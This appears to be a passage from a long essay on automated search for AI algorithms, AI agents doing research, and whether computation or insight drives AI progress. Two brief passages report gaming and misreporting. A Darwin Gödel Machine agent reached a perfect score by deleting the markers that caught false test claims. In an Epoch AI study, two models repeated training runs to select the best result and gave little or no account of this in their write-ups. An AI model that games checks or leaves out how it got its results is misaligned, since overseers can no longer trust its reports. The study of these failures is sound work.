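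For each layer, the controller chose the height and width of the filters (a convolutional network's small detectors) from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the number of filters from four options, which makes 64 combinations per layer. It also chose which earlier layers would feed into the new one. A 15-layer network has 105 possible connections between layers, so there are 64^15 × 2^105 designs, or about 5 × 10^58.

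The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, reports that the search took three to four weeks, which is equivalent to 46 to 61 years on a single GPU. The best network misclassified 3.65 per cent of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. The most similar human design misclassified 3.74 per cent, but a newer human design had already reached 3.46 per cent.

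People settled most of the design before the search began. They decided that the network would be convolutional, which filter sizes it could use, how its neurons would respond to inputs and how training would adjust its weights. The controller only arranged parts that were already known to work well together.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, showed how much this preparation helped. They picked at random from a hand-made space of designs taken from DARTS, a later system that uses gradients to guide its search, and abandoned the unpromising designs early in training. With about as much computation as DARTS used, random search reached an error of 2.85 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with a published 2.89 per cent for ENAS, a leading system with a learned controller. DARTS still did better than random search, but by less than earlier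 comparisons had suggested.

Random search can do this well only if good designs are common. If one design in a hundred is nearly as good as the best, a few hundred random tries will almost certainly include one, whether the space holds a thousand designs or 10^58. The experts who defined the space had in effect done most of the searching. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 recent papers that introduced new search methods at major conferences, and none supplied everything needed to repeat its results exactly. This made it hard to trust claims that one method beat another.

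### Starting from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) took away most of this help. Its candidates were short programs with three parts. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict answers a question, and Learn changes the memory after the program receives the right answer. Each instruction applies one of 65 operations, such as adding two lists of numbers or taking a sine. The researchers chose operations that people learn at school before calculus, so a program that needs a gradient must calculate it from these operations.

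Good programs are very rare in this space. One of the easiest tasks was to learn a linear rule, in which the answer is a weighted sum of eight numbers. Even when the researchers limited programs to the operations and length that a known solution needs, only one random program in 10 million beat the standard method. On other simple tasks the figure was as low as one in 10^12.

The researchers therefore used evolution, a local search:

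1. Start with a population of between 100 and 1,000 empty programs.
2. Pick ten at random and copy the best of them.
3. Change the copy at random, by adding or deleting an instruction, altering one of its inputs or outputs, or rewriting a whole part.
4. Test the new program, add it to the population and discard the oldest one.

On the linear task, evolution was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Evolution could build on partly useful programs, as it could on partly correct strings in the guessing game.

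The researchers' choice of test strongly affected what evolution found. In one experiment, the right answers came from a small neural network with random weights, and the programs could use only the operations that such a network needs. When each program was tested on a single network, evolution produced programs that had the network's weights written into Predict and learned nothing. When each program was tested on many networks with different weights, up to a hundred, copying no longer worked, and evolution produced backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight contributed to an error. The researchers had not put backpropagation into the search space.

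The main experiment allowed 58 operations in both Predict and Learn, and ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. At 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each core, that comes to between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 programs. If each core performed 10^10 FLOP per second, the run took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a seven-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Real and colleagues reached this speed by shrinking the pictures to at most 256 numbers, stopping weak programs early, and recognising programs that did the same thing in different ways.

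The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times. The best program distinguished two categories of CIFAR-10 pictures with 84.1 per cent accuracy. A two-layer network designed by people, and tuned with the same total computation, got 82.2 per cent. The winning program added noise to its inputs, fixed the length of its gradients and combined the weights from different stages of training, all techniques that people had already invented.

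AutoML-Zero's result is impressive for a search that started with empty programs, but Zoph and Le's network was right 96 per cent of the time on the harder task of choosing among all ten categories. Their search started with convolution, which AutoML-Zero's instructions could not express. Its programs also had no loops, so evolution would have had to discover each layer of a deep network separately. The ideas that people supplied in advance helped far more than testing 10^13 candidates.

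Evolution sometimes found methods that a person would be unlikely to write. When training time is short, a program benefits from taking large steps at first and smaller ones later. Starting from a working network, evolution found a way to shrink the steps in all 30 runs with short training, but in only 3 of 30 with longer training. One run did this by repeatedly taking an arctangent, which makes a positive number smaller, where a programmer would probably have multiplied by 0.99.

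### A learning rule that a network wrote

Reinforcement learning is a promising place to look for better algorithms. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that people often borrowed its methods from other kinds of machine learning, although those methods don't suit it very well.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes a search for the rule that updates an agent after it sees the results of its actions. A second network, called the meta-network, supplies the rule. It receives the agent's recent actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for how the agent should have acted and what it should have predicted. The agent then adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned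 by a person, so the search can also find what is useful to predict.

To improve the rule, the researchers had many agents use it to learn while playing games. They calculated how small changes in the meta-network's weights would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusted the weights to increase those rewards. Because the search follows a gradient and changes one rule continuously, it has no separate candidates to count. It ran on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU chips for 64 hours, using at most about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

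The search used 57 Atari video games to produce a rule called Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that it scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any rule written by people. The score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. Disco57 also did well on ProcGen and Crafter, which the search had not used. This is better evidence that the rule works generally than the Atari score, because the rule could have become specialised to the Atari games.

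People had supplied the games, the form of both networks, the information that the meta-network received and a few predictions with fixed meanings. Every game also produced a score, so measuring success required only playing. Given these, a search using less than a twentieth of the computation that trained GPT-3 produced a better rule than specialists had written in decades of work. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that search can replace the designer, though it replaced only one part of the design.

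### Language models that propose the changes

Later systems replace random mutation with a language model that reads a program and suggests an improvement. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, works as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a test that returns a score.
2. AlphaEvolve selects an earlier version of the program from its records, along with a few other good versions, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
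3. A language model suggests an edit to the code.
4. A computer runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first so that bad versions fail cheaply.
5. The new version and its score go into the records, and the cycle starts again.

DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve the software that trains its language model, Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into blocks, which made that operation 23 per cent faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. Another program that AlphaEvolve wrote assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers about 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when Volker Strassen's 1969 method is applied twice.

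*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar search to a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. The newer system makes the change first and then tests it. An agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. If the new version can still edit code, it joins an archive. The next version can start from any version in the archive, so an early one that scores badly can still lead to a good one.

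After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made of real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, and had begun to produce several solutions and choose between them. The search improved the tools around an existing language model, whose weights never changed.

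These systems test far fewer candidates than AutoML-Zero did. FunSearch, in the table, was DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaEvolve.

| System | Source of candidates | Number tested | What one test involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero (2020) | random mutation | about 10^13 | less than a thousandth of a second on one core |
| FunSearch (2023) | a small language model | millions | up to 20 minutes on one core |
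| AlphaEvolve (2025) | stronger language models | thousands | up to several hours on many processors |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | the coding agent itself | 80 | between 10 and 200 coding problems |

The systems worked on different problems, so the table can't show how much of the reduction is due to the language models. A rough calculation suggests why they help. Suppose an improvement needs two new instructions that are useful only together. In a search space like AutoML-Zero's, an instruction might have one of 58 operations, two inputs and one output, with ten possible memory locations for each input and output. That makes 58,000 possible instructions, so a random change would produce the right pair about once in 3.4 billion tries. A language model has been trained on many programs that contain similar pairs, and might write this one correctly once in 20 tries.

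Each of those tries takes a lot of computation. A model that uses 30 billion weights per token performs about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write 1,000 tokens, so 20 suggestions take 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP. On the earlier assumption about processor speed, AutoML-Zero could create and test a program for about a million FLOP, so 3.4 billion programs would take 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP. When each test takes so little computation, using the language model reduces the total very little.

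Now suppose each test requires training a network, which takes 10^15 FLOP. The search with the language model then takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, while the random search takes 3.4 × 10^24, ten times as much as training GPT-3. Language models therefore make the biggest difference where testing is slow, as it usually is in AI research. They are less likely to help if the improvement is unlike anything people have written. Neither total includes the compute used to train the language model, which is how it learned what good programs look like.

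### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune, one of the designers of the Darwin Gödel Machine, had argued for this general approach in *AI-GAs* (2019). He contrasted it with what he called the manual path to AI, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then try to fit them together. There could be hundreds of blocks, and nobody knows how to combine so many. Clune proposed an AI-generating algorithm, which would search for architectures and learning algorithms and create the environments in which its candidates learn.

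Clune gave two main reasons to expect his approach to work. The first was that in machine learning, methods learned from data had repeatedly replaced ones that people designed, as when learned detectors replaced handwritten rules for finding edges and shapes in pictures. The second was that evolution had already produced human intelligence. Clune accepted that his approach would need an enormous amount of computation, but thought it might still be the fastest route. He was more optimistic than Baum, who wanted people to guide the search module by module.

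The first two parts of Clune's proposal correspond to the searches by Zoph and Le and by Oh and colleagues. For the third, Clune had worked with Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley on POET, a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It trains a walker on each course and tries successful walkers on other courses. Some courses were too hard for walkers that trained on them from the start, but walkers that had first trained on other courses could learn them. A program that generates its own tasks can thus provide the intermediate steps that a local search needs, although people had decided that every task in POET would involve walking over rough ground.

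Critics can object that each of these successes relied on a search space that people built and a score that took little computing to calculate. The clearest example of such a space is Zoph and Le's menu of layers. Even in AutoML-Zero, where the researchers tried hardest to avoid building in their own ideas, they decided that a program would have a separate part for learning.

Language models have weakened this part of the objection. AlphaEvolve can write any code that its language model can, so nobody has to list the allowed instructions. The human contribution now comes from the model's training data, and is probably much larger, though harder to measure.

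The point about scores is more serious. Testing directly whether a new algorithm improves the largest models means training one with it, which takes around 10^27 FLOP. Even a search with only 80 candidates, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, would then use as much compute as 80 of the largest training runs. Researchers instead test ideas on small models and have to hope that the benefits last as models grow. If they don't, the search won't detect it unless somebody runs larger tests.

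A program can also get a high automatic score without doing what the researchers intended. Zhang and colleagues tried using their system to stop agents from claiming to have run software tests when they hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program used to detect false claims. A person who read the code could see what had happened, but reading every candidate would remove much of the advantage of an automatic search.

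### AI agents as researchers in 2026

By 2026 companies were giving AI agents whole research tasks, in which the agent reads code, thinks of an idea, runs experiments and decides what to try next. The agents have done best where success is easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026) say in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can already do software engineering for AI research, create datasets and search freely for ways to improve on a defined measure.

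Speed is one such measure. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes how, in January 2026, an AI system called TTT-Discover rewrote a GPU routine used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. The new routine was more than 15 per cent faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought its strategy was similar to the best human ones, but better executed.

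The same essay discusses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI systems are credited with helping to make four recent improvements. The essay describes some human contributions as deeper, such as the optimiser Muon, which in October 2024 cut the training time by 21 per cent, from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Muon came from original research into the mathematics of weight updates, whereas the GPU routine was a better version of something people already knew how to do. Two examples can't establish a general pattern, but they fit the idea that language models are best at proposing changes similar to ones they have seen.

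OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes more broadly how agents work inside a company. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the share of research tasks its agents completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rise could be due to researchers changing which tasks they gave the agents.

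The success rate also depended on the kind of work: it was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. In a hypothetical choice, the median researcher would still have given up 30 per cent of the team's computing power, or 40 per cent of its staff, to keep the agents. But people had chosen these tasks and could judge the results, so the figures don't show whether agents could run the research themselves.

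Owen and Bye at Epoch AI tested something closer to this. They asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP if the GPUs were H100s running at the speed assumed earlier.

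On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Training involves chance, so scores vary from run to run. The best of ten runs of a useless method will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above its typical run. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Any search with a noisy score has this problem, because testing more candidates makes it more likely that the winner was merely lucky. AutoML-Zero dealt with it by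 choosing its final program on tasks that the search had not used.

The compute needed for each test probably mattered too. If a useful experiment took 30 GPU-hours, each model could run only a hundred, so it needed good ideas from the start. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had evidently memorised details of SDPO during training but still did not match the original result. Astra came closest, with a partial version of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method, got several bad results and abandoned it. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

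*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI researchers are too narrow because they cover only tasks whose results are easy to verify. In each of its two case studies, researchers gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation, then asked the paper's authors to grade the work. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the results in both cases. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on answers that differ from their own. Still, the agents could write any program and had plenty of computation to run it, but they had no score for whether a result was worth having and had to judge that themselves.

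## Gains from hardware and gains from better algorithms

If intelligent software has to be found by massive search, progress in AI should follow the available computation, and small teams with good ideas but modest computers should fail. If good starting conditions are enough, a new insight should sometimes bring a large gain on the same hardware. Both predictions could partly hold, because an insight might help only people who own large computers.

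### What researchers expected

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for computation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years. Researchers built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first and then held the programs back, until a more general method with far more computation overtook them. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, and Sutton finds similar histories in speech recognition and computer vision.

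Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If computers never improved, researchers would have little choice but to add human knowledge to their systems. But computers improve enormously in little more time than a typical project takes, and the added knowledge then becomes a hindrance. Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, and that people should therefore build in only search and learning, the methods for discovering those contents.

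Sutton's examples show that handwritten knowledge lost, but they don't show that computation alone was enough to win. By Sutton's account, the extra computation helped only once researchers had found a way to use it well, and finding one took insight. Chess programs also kept improving after 1997 for reasons other than faster machines. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov that year, examined about 200 million positions a second. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone and examining fewer than 20,000 positions a second, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a top grandmaster's score.

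Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in 2008. He did not think hardware was limiting AGI, because making proper use of even a billion operations a second would be a tremendous challenge. He thought the field lacked understanding, and said he would rather have ten promising researchers and ten students than a Manhattan Project. At a billion operations a second, training GPT-3 would take ten million years, so the approach that eventually worked needed far more computing power than he had in mind. A better approach might not need that much, but nobody has found one.

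In 2012 Goertzel, who was designing a mind by hand, blamed weak computers for much of the field's past failure. Even a hand-designed mind may need powerful hardware, because a system that organises itself may need a lot of computing capacity before it does anything interesting. This makes failures hard to interpret, since nobody knows in advance how large a computer the right design would need.

The physicist Steve Hsu (2009) drew another conclusion from Baum's book. In *Eric Baum*, he complains that most estimates cover the computation needed to simulate a brain but not the computation needed to evolve one. He guessed that the best hope was to "cheat" by emulating the brain as much as possible, since evolution has already done that search. He added that if Baum was right, the future might be machine learning guided by workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.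 That was a good guess, since such workers labelled the ImageNet photographs, and companies still pay people to write examples for language models and rate their answers. So far, developers have copied what brains produce much more than how they are wired.

### The falling cost of a fixed result

Researchers separate the two kinds of gain by measuring how much computation methods from different years need to reach the same result. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that did this for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the training computation needed to match the network that first succeeded on ImageNet fell 44-fold. Moore's law, by which chips improve twofold about every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period.

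*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard estimate for language models. It fits equations to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023, relating a model's error to its size, the amount of training text and the year. Improvement over the years that size and text can't explain counts as better algorithms. On this measure, the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Because halvings compound, that interval implies a very wide range over ten years. Halving every eight months reduces the computation needed by a factor of 33,000, but halving every 14 months reduces it by a factor of 380, and every five months by 17 million.

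Although the central estimate is still far above the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years, which seems to favour insight, Ho and colleagues found that growth in training computation contributed even more to performance than better algorithms did. Developers increased this computation about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period, mostly by buying more chips and running them for longer.

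### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues checked the historical estimate by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that was standard for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so some improvements must have overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and two further changes brought the total gain to a factor of about 76, compared with 22,000 in the estimate from published results.

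Most of the missing gain appeared in comparisons of models of different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a low standard of accuracy and 29-fold at a higher one. If the trend continues up to the training budgets of 2023, around 10^22 FLOP, switching to an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain.

Correcting how developers divide computation between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7, assuming they had followed a rule published in 2020. That rule implied that a developer with 100 times as much computation should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Work published in 2022 showed that both should grow about tenfold. With the smaller improvements, the total gain is a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, this correction and the change described before it account for 88 per cent of that gain.

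The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. They also depend on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. But if they are even roughly right, better algorithms have helped small projects much less than large ones. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, which an H100 can do in under half a minute, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, less than hardware did.

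The transformer, an insight published by eight people, brought a modest gain on a small computer and an enormous one on a huge computer. Insight and computation therefore multiply each other's effects, which neither prediction allowed for. This also makes the best insights hard to recognise. A small team might well discard an algorithm that does worse than its rivals at small scale, even though, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, such an algorithm could do better at large scale.

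The apparent rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company invents nothing new but buys more computation each year to train a larger model, always with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The models' efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always about twice as efficient as those.

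*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer measurement and reports two estimates by others that cover all stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | initial training on text, 2012–2023, from published results | 2.8-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the same, reconstructed from experiments | 2.1-fold |
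| Cunningham and colleagues | reaching GPT-2's accuracy at predicting text, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, reporting a 2025 estimate | all stages of training | 3.5-fold |
| Cunningham and colleagues, reporting a 2026 estimate | all stages of training | 10-fold |

The estimates for all stages are less certain because companies have published little about their training computation since 2024. Some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may instead come from better data. Filtering web pages more carefully, for example, lets a model learn more from each FLOP without changing the learning method.

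### Most of the computing goes to experiments

The FLOP count of a final training run leaves out the computation that developers use to work out what to train. Epoch AI estimated the cost of this computation for OpenAI in 2024, using press reports of figures the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development, in addition to $1.8 billion on running its models for users. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

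The investor documents included projections for the end of the year, and Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each training run, but the main conclusion would hold even if the errors were quite large. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of the models, Epoch AI assumed that between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. The highest figures give a cost of $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the research and development total.

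Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, later disclosed their spending when they went public. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final training runs at 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent for OpenAI.

Much of AI software design, then, is itself a search through trials that take a lot of computation. A researcher thinks of a change, trains a model with it, and uses the result to decide whether to keep it. For example, in the 2022 work on dividing a training budget, researchers trained more than 400 models to reach a conclusion that fits in one sentence. Others can now use that conclusion without repeating the runs.

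Denain and Wu expected companies behind the leaders to need fewer experiments, since they can learn from others what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, and Anthropic has accused the company of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, since it is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether Denain and Wu were right.

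Spending is only a rough measure of the search. Some of it goes to producing artificial training data, which is not trial and error. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments make up a smaller share of the FLOP than of the cost. And a company's spending doesn't show how much searching the task required, because a richer company can afford to test worse ideas.

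Counting only the final training run, and not the experiments behind it, can exaggerate how much progress came from better algorithms rather than hardware. OpenAI's GPT-5 used less computation in its final training run than GPT-4.5 did, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that developing GPT-5 probably took more computation in total, since OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

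### If the software comes late

Many early forecasts assumed that software would soon follow hardware. Moravec and others argued that computers more powerful than the human brain would be cheap within a few decades, that somebody would probably write the software within two decades after that, and that human-level AI would therefore probably arrive before 2060. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines this argument and considers what would follow if the software took longer.

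Suppose the first human-level program needs a $1 billion computer. Its owners can run only one copy until chips get cheaper. If the same program arrives 20 years later, and the price of computing has halved every two years, the same money buys enough hardware to run about a thousand copies from the start. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg concluded that if AI brings about a period of explosive change, that period is likely to be slower and more predictable if it comes early than if it comes late. Salamon (2011) added that by the time the software exists, there may be enough hardware to run it much faster than human speed.

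This reasoning works best if the missing ingredient is an idea, which could arrive long after the hardware is ready. If people can find the software only by massive search, the date depends largely on when the hardware is ready, and a hardware surplus has less time to build up. But whoever completes the search will still have the huge computer it required, and could use it to run the software.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. If AI reached the level of expert researchers and took as much computing power to run as today's models, OpenAI could have the equivalent of 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The sudden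 abundance that Shulman and Sandberg expected if the software arrived late could also follow a massive computational search.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asked whether the process of using AI to make better AI would die out or keep accelerating. Even twenty million AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and if every idea needs an experiment that takes a lot of computing, a shortage of computers could stop the process early.

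Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing, using what economists call the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity above 1 means that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by choosing better ones. If it is below 1, the number of experiments limits progress however many researchers there are. The table shows what their equation implies if labour grows a millionfold while computing stays fixed, assuming the two mattered equally at the start.

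| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in effective research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | about 320,000-fold |
| 1 | 1,000-fold |
| 0.5 | just under twofold |
| 0 | none |

Whitfill and Wu's data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 yearly observations. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. This seems to show that companies readily substitute computing for employees, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the leading models also grew, so an experiment close to their size became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

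Depending on which estimate is right, labour and computing can replace each other almost completely or not at all. The second estimate also has a serious weakness, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing and assumed that it was always a third of training computing, in every company and every year. A fixed fraction, whatever its size, implies that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing, or, more cheaply, asking managers whether they would gain more from doubling their researchers or their computers.

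Chan and colleagues are more inclined to expect acceleration. They rely on estimates from three areas of AI, where each doubling of research effort went with between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of software efficiency. If the number of efficiency doublings is above 1, fully automated research would speed itself up, because each improvement would add more AI labour than the next improvement needed. If efficiency first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 76 per cent as long as the one before, progress after nine doublings, or about 17 months, would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

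That calculation leaves out any shortage of computing or data, and for two of the three areas the range of plausible values extends below 1. The estimates are probably also too high for a world with fixed hardware, since they come from years in which computing grew rapidly and, as the transformer shows, some improvements in software depend on that growth. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability equals its training computation multiplied by the smaller of that computation and the quality of its algorithms. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling both raises capability to 40,000, but doubling only the quality of the algorithms changes nothing, so in such a world even brilliant AI researchers would soon stop making progress without new computers.

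One reply is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. If hardware stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for different algorithms.

Human labor, like computing, could be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to be done, some of which only people can do. Running more copies of an AI speeds up the tasks it can already do, but research still has to wait for the human ones. Progress then depends on whether better AI takes over those tasks, as well as on how efficiently it does the others.

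Cunningham and colleagues also compared AI's current contribution with what it would take for progress to accelerate without extra people or chips. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year, so tripling effort seems to triple efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. To keep the process going, those seven points would have to triple research productivity again, which means raising it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

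The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that a recent model had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues consider this very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain is only 9 per cent a point, compounded. They think the gain per point has been rising, and Chan and colleagues expect that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

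Much depends on whether small experiments can show what will work at a large scale. The history of the transformer offers some evidence that they can. Its advantage looked modest at any one small size, but Gundlach and colleagues could see it growing with size by comparing models with fewer than 30 million weights. However, they already knew which design had won.
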